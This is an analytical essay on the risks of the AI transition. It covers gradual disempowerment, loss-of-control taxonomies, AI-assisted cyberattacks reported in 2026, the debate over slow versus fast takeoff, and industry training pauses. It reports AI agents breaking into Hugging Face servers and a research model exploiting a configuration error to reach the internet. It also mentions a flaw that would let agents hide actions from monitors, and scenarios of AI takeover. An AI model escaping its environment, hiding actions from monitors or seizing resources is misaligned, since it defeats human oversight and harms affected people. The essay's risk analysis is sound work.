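Sharing a model also has a large advantage because one repair reaches everyone. Ten hospitals with separate systems would need ten repairs, and the poorest might wait months for its own. Barak thinks that if developers can detect and patch attacks on AI systems, securing many different computer systems could partly turn into securing one common layer of AI. So relying on the same few models probably makes ordinary failures easier to contain, but a rare failure that affects everyone at once much harder to contain.

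### Competition that punishes caution

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight will be at a serious disadvantage against companies that hand control to AI. Take two lenders that use the same AI system to assess loans. One has an employee check every decision, which takes two days and costs $40 per loan. The other approves loans in a minute for $2 each. Suppose the system makes a disastrous mistake about once in twenty years, and checking prevents an average of $50 in damage per loan. Checking is the better policy, since it costs only $38 more per loan. But in nineteen years out of twenty the careful lender looks slow and expensive, and it may go out of business before the mistake happens.

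The incentive is weaker still when somebody else pays for the failure. Barak points out that a security bug costs a software developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, complaining that "for decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap". Kulveit and colleagues add that the law makes human workers more expensive through minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while few such costs apply to AI systems.

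A company can be cautious in some ways without losing out to competitors. Customers leave a bank that keeps losing their money, and courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause. These pressures work well against frequent, visible errors but badly against failures that are rare, hard to trace, or more damaging than the company could ever pay for. The most serious AI failures may well be of this kind.

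### When institutions no longer need people

In all these cases, people in the institution still want to contain the failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a deeper weakness, in which the people and systems running an institution have less and less reason to serve everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have stayed roughly in line with what people want partly because people control them explicitly, through voting, strikes and consumer choices, and partly because institutions could not function without people. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Firms produce what people want because people have wages to spend. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices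 and fight wars, and even a totalitarian state needs people to serve in its security forces. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed governments to become more responsive, for example by educating the public and extending political rights.

AI could weaken this dependence in several steps. As it takes over more work, less money goes to workers, so they have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what they want. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, which gives them less reason to represent their citizens. Companies that profit from the change use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, and without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. Barak gives the example of governments' dependence on human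 tax officials, who can leak documents, blow the whistle or resign if they are ordered to go after the government's opponents. A data centre full of AI tax agents might do none of these things.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain prosperous but lose their influence over what the economy does. In the worse one, people can no longer afford land and energy because AI systems outbid them. Such a process would be difficult to contain even if it took decades. Growth could look excellent for most of that time, so there might be no clear moment to raise a warning, and people would be losing the means to respond while still arguing about whether anything was wrong.

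### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios like this leave out most of what societies do when something threatens them. He criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, he argues, every one of the many feedback loops makes matters worse, nobody organises, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

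He also thinks they neglect how people interpret events. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. People will likewise respond to what they believe about AI, and they may resist losing power long before they have lost it. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

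Such resistance has happened before. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht describes how the American dockworkers' union blocked the automation of ports, even though the economic gains were clear and rival countries had already automated theirs. The growth of nuclear power in the United States stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island. Leicht expects AI to threaten workers who are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers.

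The critique is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that the pressures on each institution spill over into the others, so a government trying to protect workers would face companies with growing power over politics. This is a good reason to think that resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Jedlička himself suggests that fear of advanced AI could produce a sudden social rupture, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

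Firms do replace workers when machines are cheaper, and there is historical evidence that states became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens. There is weaker evidence for the argument's claim that citizens would lose their rights once states stopped needing them. Retired people do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet governments pay them pensions, largely because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, and that a society in which almost nobody's work matters would be new. That's true, but it also means they can't use history to settle the question in their favour.

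No one has demonstrated how corporate wealth would lead to political control, either. Companies lobby, but it is unclear why they would keep beating a majority of voters on an issue those voters care about deeply. Barak thinks a permanent underclass would be untenable as long as democracy survives, partly because American voters share a dislike of AI across party lines. The claim that the loss of influence would be irreversible has the least support. It would be much more convincing if AI systems already ran the police and the army, because a government could then ignore the public more safely.

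### The state of vulnerability

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, set aside gradual disempowerment because it is so uncertain, and study harms set off by a particular event. They sort these events by how many people are affected and how badly, and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some damage but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

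A society is in a "state of vulnerability" when advanced AI systems have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them on their own, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. People in a room full of gas are in a similar position, because they are unharmed but their safety depends on nobody striking a match.

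They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressures towards it carefully, since AI capabilities keep improving and governments and companies have growing reasons to use AI in critical work. They also think a trigger would very likely come eventually, because malfunctions would happen even if researchers solved alignment. Once in this state, society would have to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" through emergency plans, constant monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do.

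The likelihood of an eventual trigger depends on how the yearly chance of one changes over time. If the chance is 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one trigger in fifty years is about 40 percent. If it starts at 1 percent but halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2 percent. Stix and colleagues give no numerical estimates. They give a good reason to doubt that the yearly chance would fall to zero, but it could still fall far enough that a trigger remains unlikely.

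Their practical advice doesn't depend on these odds. They recommend checking where people use each system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, then removing any access or permissions it doesn't need for its task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, could reach an internet connection that nobody had meant them to use. Institutions can do this now, without knowing how capable the next model will be or what goals it will have.

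### The case that AI strengthens institutions

The same technology can speed up the response. In the bank example, an AI monitor that detected the intruder within minutes would cut the response from nine hours to about three, so the bank could stop even the four-hour attack before it finished.

Barak argues that in cybersecurity AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers. Much software is insecure because companies prefer to pay programmers to add features rather than fix bugs. If AI makes programming almost free, they can do both. He cites TeX, a typesetting program that has almost no bugs because its creator, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. In the longer run, AI could help prove mathematically that widely used programs do what they should.

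Many computer break-ins succeed because routine security work is neglected. A hospital or city hall often can't afford staff to install every update and watch its network at night, but it could afford AI agents to do so. Barak argues more generally that if intelligence grows with computing power, and well-meaning organisations have much more computing power than criminals, they should be able to anticipate most attacks.

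AI could also help institutions that oversee other institutions. Barak notes that nobody can hide wrongdoing from an AI auditor by burying it in documents. People can also erase the auditor's memory afterwards, so a government might show the auditor secrets that it would never show a human inspector.

Public agencies have similar hopes. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes its work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on using AI to strengthen systems, detect threats and automate responses. Futurescot reports that the NCSC imagines "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that contain breaches at machine speed.

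Barak concedes that attackers may gain in the short run, because they may adopt AI before defenders do. He works at OpenAI, which sells the kind of system he hopes defenders will use, though he writes that the opinions are his own.

### What cyber agencies reported in autumn 2026

The short run has gone roughly as he feared. On 24 November 2026 Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed attacks carried out with the help of an AI agent. The NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) page reports that the victims included operators of critical infrastructure, that the attacks affected at least two sectors, and that the attackers got into the victim's systems in every case the agency knew about. Those cases may overstate how often such attacks work, because organisations are more likely to notice and report a successful break-in than a failed attempt, and the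 agency had only just begun to receive these reports.

On the same day the British agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a guide to defending against attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed to test an organisation's own defences with cheap, open AI models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of these attacks took services offline or breached systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). Attackers reportedly used one of the tools, Artex, in a breach at the European Commission in October.

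The British agency also found much that supports Barak. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and good standard practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The AI tools are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. But the agency's David Chismon has said AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

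The NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, compared with 204 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *NCSC*. That would be a fall of about 60 percent if the agency counted the same way both times, which is uncertain. The later count also stops on 31 August, just before the rise the agency described in November.

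The NCSC earlier forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. The autumn reports are consistent with this, since they describe people using AI agents against familiar weaknesses. But the agency sounds increasingly worried. *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and in December the agency used the phrase "major step change" in the title of another post about AI's offensive abilities.

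We can learn more from the reports about institutions than about the balance between attack and defence. If standard practice would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, the victims only needed to use the technology they already had. Barak may be right that AI will make such practice cheaper, and Britain is now paying for more of it, including £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy. Cheap programming will help least with the machinery that runs power stations and waterworks. Some of it is decades old, and ITPro reports that such systems can be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls. Their operators would have to replace the equipment, which takes much longer than writing a software update.

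## Whether a longer period of strain makes the transition more dangerous

Operators of old power stations and waterworks need years to replace their equipment. A slower AI transition would give them those years, but it would also leave the old equipment exposed to AI-powered attacks for longer. So if the hazard is going to rise, it isn't obvious whether a society should go through the dangerous period slowly or quickly.

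### Adding up the risk

This formula gives the total risk of the passage:

**total risk = 1 − exp(−sum of hazard × time)**

The total hazard of the transition, H, is the sum of each stage's yearly hazard multiplied by its length in years. The probability of at least one disaster is 1 − exp(−H), which is only slightly lower than H when H is small.

Suppose AI passes through four levels of capability, with a higher hazard at each. All the numbers here are invented.

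| Path | Yearly hazard at the four levels | Time at each level | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1, 2, 4 and 8% | 1 year | 13.9% |
| Fast, same hazards | 1, 2, 4 and 8% | 3 months | 3.7% |
| Fast, hazards five times as high | 5, 10, 20 and 40% | 3 months | 17.1% |

If speed has no effect on the hazards, passing through in one year is much safer than taking four. The fast path becomes more dangerous if haste makes every level more than four times as hazardous, because the slow path takes four times as long.

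Whether a longer period of strain is more dangerous depends partly on where the danger comes from. Some dangers accumulate with time. The attackers whom the British and Swiss agencies described in autumn 2026 used AI that already existed, and another year gives them more chances even if no company releases a new model. Other dangers come with each new model, especially when its developer first trains and tests it, as in the Hugging Face incident. If all the danger were of this second kind, a transition four times as fast would fit four years of risky tests into one. The yearly risk would be four times as high, but the total risk would stay the same.

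Haste would then increase the total danger only if it made each test more dangerous. It probably would, for example because engineers had no time to fix the faults they found in the previous test. So people who think most of the danger comes from new models have good reason to prefer a slow transition, and more reason than people who worry mainly about criminals using existing models.

The table also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable systems arrive. If some hazard remains, the fast path is exposed to it for three more years, because those systems arrive three years earlier. The argument for getting the transition over with therefore depends on the remaining hazard being fairly low. Over the first ten years, even if haste itself does no harm, the fast path is worse whenever that hazard is above 3.75 percent a year, the average of the four levels.

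### The case for going slowly

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's early strategy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) Its two authors didn't work at OpenAI and didn't fully accept the argument, but they found it stronger than they had expected.

One argument for gradual progress is that it helps safety work and regulation keep up with capabilities. Governments usually regulate in response to something they have seen, and then need time to draft and pass the rules. If progress is continuous, each system is only slightly more capable than the last, so safeguards that worked before are more likely to work again. Researchers can also use one generation of models to help align the next, which could work well if alignment research is easier for people to check than to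 do. One commenter doubted that this would work for long, because people testing a system smarter than themselves would have to ask it questions whose answers they didn't know.

A slow transition also leaves more time to learn from warning incidents, which are failures serious enough to change what people do but mild enough to recover from. Repairs take time however fast AI is improving. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after a security overhaul and about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about half in eleven weeks. If they doubled every month, they would grow nearly sixfold, and a far more capable generation of models would arrive before engineers had finished repairing the safeguards for the previous one.

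People can still fail to learn from a warning. They can easily dismiss one in which nobody gets hurt, and may respond clumsily if the damage is severe. In *Going faster will only slow AI down*, the columnist John Thornhill warns that a disaster could provoke a furious backlash and excessive regulation. The warning also has to resemble the failure that comes later. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents left tens of thousands of messages and files behind. If systems hid their failures, people could learn very little even from a slow transition.

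The essay argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a similar reason for changing his mind about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he wondered what they would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal.

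This reasoning can also support reaching AGI sooner, since early haste might be worth it if it makes later progress more gradual and leaves more time during takeoff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in his essay "Planning for AGI and beyond". The conclusion favors a company that wants to build AGI, and one commenter who had tried explaining it to others found that they suspected motivated reasoning. Another commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies probably have more control over when they train the next model than over how much better it is.

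### The case that a smooth passage still ends badly

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes mostly optimistic assumptions: progress is gradual, AI systems are somewhat kind, experiments on near-human AI reveal how slightly stronger systems will behave, and defensive AI stops any system that tries to take over. But it also assumes that alignment isn't fully solved, so nobody can safely rely on the most capable systems. Under these assumptions, the paper predicts that most biological humans will die out 10 to 80 years later, and it calls 80 years very unrealistic.

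The argument is that competition between AI systems that can copy and modify themselves will favor those that care most about acquiring resources. Those systems will acquire more and make more copies, so their descendants will become a growing share of the population. As long as the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter and energy, even fairly selfish systems can leave the Earth alone and lose little by it. Once they have claimed everything else, they will have more reason to take the land and sunlight set aside for people. AI systems may also think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so a single year could contain centuries of this selection.

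This has been compared to a game of *Factorio*, in which a stranded traveller builds factories on a planet with native creatures. The player tried hard not to harm the creatures, but the only oil nearby lay under one of their colonies, and getting rid of a small colony would have been very easy. European empires often gave in to similar temptations, though the people who ran those empires had ordinary human values.

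In the formula, this kind of danger has no end date, so even a small, steady yearly hazard eventually makes disaster likely. Hurrying wouldn't help, because people would only reach the competitive world sooner.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that nobody stops the selection. The author accepts that AI systems might agree to prevent it, and says an early enough agreement would solve the problem. But the scenario begins with kind and extremely capable systems, and it is unclear why they would wait too long. The author admits to being very uncertain. One commenter compared planning for such a future to standing beside an early steam engine in 1712 and trying to make the Industrial Revolution go well.

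A smooth transition could also go wrong in a less exotic way, through the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that this loss would not be permanent if people kept the right to make decisions, had something to replace the AI with, and had institutions able to change the arrangement. These conditions are worth checking during a long transition, because a society could lose all three in a decade even if there were very few accidents.

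On the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* takes the more extreme position that the speed of takeoff does not affect the outcome. In this view, AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, and it doesn't much matter whether this takes a weekend or thirty years.

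The arithmetic supports this if the final step is dangerous enough. Suppose building superintelligence carries a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, on top of the risks along the way. The total risk is then 95.7 percent on the slow path in the table and 95.2 percent on the fast path with the same yearly hazards, a difference too small to matter.

But this assumes the 95 percent risk of the final step stays the same however long the transition takes. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If four years of work brought it down to 20 percent and one year did almost nothing, the slow path would be far safer. So the disagreement is about whether people can make superintelligence safe in the time a slow transition would give them. According to the website, the only safe course is not to build it, at least for now.

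They do think speed matters for when to act. Human ancestors took millions of years to get "halfway to the moon", and people then finished the journey in two days. If AI might advance as suddenly, waiting until it is slightly better than people at everything could leave almost no time to respond.

### The same system in two worlds

Suppose the same very powerful AI system arrives in two worlds. The inexperienced world has computers and the internet but has never used AI. The dependent world has used AI for ten years, and AI now runs much of its banking, logistics, medicine and government.

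The dependent world has better defences than the inexperienced one, where the first AI that lies well will easily deceive people. Its engineers have seen thousands of AI failures and know what they look like. It also has weaker AI systems that can watch the new one, software that those systems have searched for flaws, courts that have decided who pays for AI's mistakes, and people who have learned to distrust a convincing voice on the phone.

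The inexperienced world has a better fallback. Its clerks, doctors and dispatchers still do all the work themselves, so if the system misbehaves, people can switch it off without losing anything they had before it arrived. In the dependent world, switching AI off might stop food deliveries. The new system could also do more harm there from the start, because it could take over connections and permissions that older systems already had.

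In an invented example, 30 percent of serious failures in the inexperienced world escape containment and each escape costs $10 billion, so the average loss per serious failure is $3 billion. In the dependent world, only 5 percent escape, but each escape costs $100 billion, so the average loss is $5 billion. The dependent world loses more on average even though its failures escape one-sixth as often. If it had kept enough trained staff and manual procedures to halve the damage from each escape, its average loss would be $2.5 billion, which is less than the inexperienced world's.

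The inexperienced world also can't keep its advantage for long, because its fallback protects it only while it refuses to use the technology. The new system offers cheap labour of every kind, so firms will start depending on it within months, without the experience that the other world gained from ten years of weaker systems. The dependent world therefore seems the better place to meet a powerful new system, provided it has kept some ability to live without AI.

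This supports the case for a slow transition, but only if people use the time well. Ten years of AI use won't automatically produce good monitors and sensible laws, and will probably erode skills and manual procedures unless someone pays to maintain them.

### Amodei's proposal and the training pauses

Amodei's essay is the most prominent proposal by an AI developer to slow the transition. He gives two reasons for writing it. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would be far larger than the one on Hugging Face, which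 reached 41 of the company's servers, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name.

Amodei doesn't want to stop training altogether. He wants companies to take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He proposes three steps:

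1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need help from governments because it is legally difficult.
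3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI had already slowed down before the essay appeared. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for succeeding.) Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

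In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

On 30 November, when Amodei published a second part of his essay, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next leading model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety, security and compliance work. Smaller research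 projects continued.

The second essay also sets out principles for American legislation. The government or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. The principles also include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety techniques improved.

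These pauses are short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If capabilities double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. But the pauses show that a leading company can stop its most important work for a few weeks and survive commercially. Before 2026, many people would have doubted that any leading company would try.

### Objections to slowing down

A company that slows down may hand the lead to a less careful one. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Amodei thinks that voluntary measures won't be enough and that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

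The same worry applies to countries, especially China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. On this view, if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would get less help and slow down too.

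Giving up computing power might also set American companies back less than it seems, because each step forward takes several times as much computing power as the last. For example, if each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by about a third of a step.

This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown loses the race. It works better for delays of a few months than for the one or two years Amodei wants, because a lead of six or seven months leaves little room for error. ChinaTalk itself expects limits on computing power or on automated AI research to use up much of the American lead. It is more optimistic about delaying the release of finished models for longer, but that wouldn't slow capability growth inside the companies, where the incidents of 2026 began.

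An agreement with China would avoid the problem, but the political prospects look poor. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions would help the United States keep its lead while it slowed down, but they make the cooperation in his third step harder to get.

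Another objection is that if a law stops large training runs while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up, and the first company to train a model afterwards can make a much bigger leap. Suppose the computing power available for one training run triples every year. After a two-year ban, the next model could use nine times as much as the last. After Anthropic's six-week delay, it could use about 13 percent more. So the objection is serious for long bans on training but weak for pauses like those of 2026. Limiting chip production as well would mostly remove the objection. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* thought chip factories would be easier to coordinate than software because their supply chains depend on so few companies.

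Another commenter suggested that a pause gains about six months now but loses three months later, because chips improve during the pause while research into better algorithms mostly stops. Under the invented hazards in the table, this looks like a good trade, since six extra months at the 2 percent level add 1 percentage point to the sum and three fewer months at the 8 percent level remove 2. But someone else in the discussion thought that time at the higher level is ten times as valuable for alignment research. If so, the pause loses much more useful research time than it gains. Both the six-for-three trade and the tenfold figure are guesses.

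A slowdown also lengthens exposure to risk. In the table, spending a second year at the 4 percent level would raise the total risk from 13.9 to 17.3 percent if nothing else changed. To offset that increase, people would have to learn enough during the extra year to cut the last level's hazard from 8 percent to about 4. If they cut it to 2, the total risk would fall to 12.2 percent. The added risk may be smaller in practice, since a developer can't lose control of a new model during training if it isn't training one. But a training pause doesn't stop criminals from using models that are already available.

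Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages carelessness, but he doesn't think AI companies should set their own pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing everyone down, and a leader benefits from rules that make it harder to catch up. Even if Amodei is sincere, the public shouldn't have to depend on his sincerity. This is a strong argument for putting limits in law and giving regulators the power to enforce them, but it isn't an argument against the limits themselves. Amodei's second essay also asks for legislation.

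### Whether the incidents of 2026 brought lasting correction

The case for a slow transition depends on people learning from small failures. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated its research systems, monitored more of its agents and delayed important training. Two months later, another of its models got onto the internet through a configuration error. The first repairs had clearly missed something, though this time OpenAI contained the problem.

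OpenAI went further in the second round. It now trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training in October. OpenAI had learned to look for new failures as well as to prevent a repeat of the last one.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times reported this in October. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its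 agents. Many smaller warnings had apparently gone unnoticed or unreported until the company looked for them in response to the large one.

OpenAI has also delayed products. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases down. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that by early December the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available and OpenAI had agreed to let in outside evaluators in some form. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new model was safer or the company had become more willing to release it.

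The incidents led to more correction than sceptics of voluntary safety might have expected, but it is too early to call it lasting. The changes are a few months old, they cost money every day, and the companies can undo most of them without anyone's permission. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if its security isn't good enough by January. It became a public company on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion, so it will make that decision while answering to shareholders who presumably want the next model released.

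## Why a sudden jump in capability is considered unlikely

Pausing for a few weeks to repair safeguards would do little good if a single training run then brought as much progress as the previous ten years. Researchers disagree about whether such a jump is possible, partly because they use "sudden" to mean several things.

### Jumps, fast growth and sudden effects

Growth can be extremely fast without a discontinuity, or break in the trend. Time horizons that double every four months become 64 times as long in two years, even though each doubling takes the same amount of time as the last.

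A smooth rise in capability can also have sudden effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about a slightly better benchmark result in the year it rises from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it rises from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same throughout, but few people would have paid attention to it while the numbers were small.

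These differences affect how well people can prepare. Studying the trend gives no warning of a true discontinuity. It does give warning of fast growth, but perhaps not enough time to act. If capability rises smoothly but has sudden effects, only people who weren't measuring the right thing will be surprised.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of a discontinuity in years. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If a new invention now reaches 800 units, it has brought 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

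*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead defines a slow takeoff by economic output. World output must double over four years, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles in a single year. It currently takes about 25 years to double.

The economy can pass this test while changing very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can do everything people can, so total output is AI output plus human output. It also assumes that AI output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output fixed at 100.

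| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would take it past double. It then doubles again in the fifth year, so this counts as a slow takeoff, even though the economy still looks normal in year 1.

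If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would fail Christiano's test. Total output would have grown by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling began, even though AI output grew smoothly. The test measures how much the economy changes before growth becomes explosive, so a "fast" result doesn't require a discontinuity.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff starts from the common observation that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first.

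He also expects people to see powerful AI coming and invest heavily in it. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on a less capable AI that still transformed the world, and earned enormous profits for those six months. With many well-funded groups looking for such opportunities, they are unlikely to all miss an easy improvement for years, so there should be few large gains left for one group to make all at once.

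The remaining premise is Christiano's view that an AI slightly below "incredibly intelligent" would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. If so, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrive. He suggests that AI able to cause 50 percent annual growth would come before AI able to cause 100 percent, probably by years rather than months.

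All of these premises are necessary. A bridge nine tenths of the way across a river is easier to build than a complete one, but nobody can use it. If AI were like that, weaker versions could come first and still leave the world unprepared. The premise about competition has become much easier to believe since 2018, now that several companies are racing to build the best models. Christiano was never certain of his conclusion, and according to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance at the time of his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky.

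### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts investigated how often technology jumps. Its researchers collected examples that people thought might be discontinuous, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and looked for historical data on related measures of progress. At each data point, they judged whether earlier progress had been roughly linear or exponential and calculated how many years ahead of that trend the new result was. They called a discontinuity moderate if it equaled at least ten years of earlier progress and large if it equaled at least a hundred. They also judged whether each one was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from the earlier trend and wasn't just an outlier in messy data.

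Of 38 trends examined in 21 areas, 20 had a discontinuity equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a hundred. Most of these discontinuities were not robust. Only ten events produced large, robust ones, and these affected 12 of the trends.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten jumps, which include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile, and nuclear weapons. Conventional explosives had taken about a thousand years to become roughly four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were then thousands of times more powerful, a gain that would have taken about 7,000 years at the earlier rate.

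Nearly a third of the trends had a large, robust discontinuity. This would count against Christiano's view if the trends were typical, but the researchers chose ones that seemed likely to contain a discontinuity, so AI Impacts treats the result only as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* took a less selective approach. He found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of them would prove large and robust on closer inspection, which gives 4 in 50. He thought even this might be too high.

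The rate of discontinuities also depends on the period studied. AI Impacts found an average of about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, or roughly a 1 percent chance per trend in any decade, but they accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the trends. Grace came to think that discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

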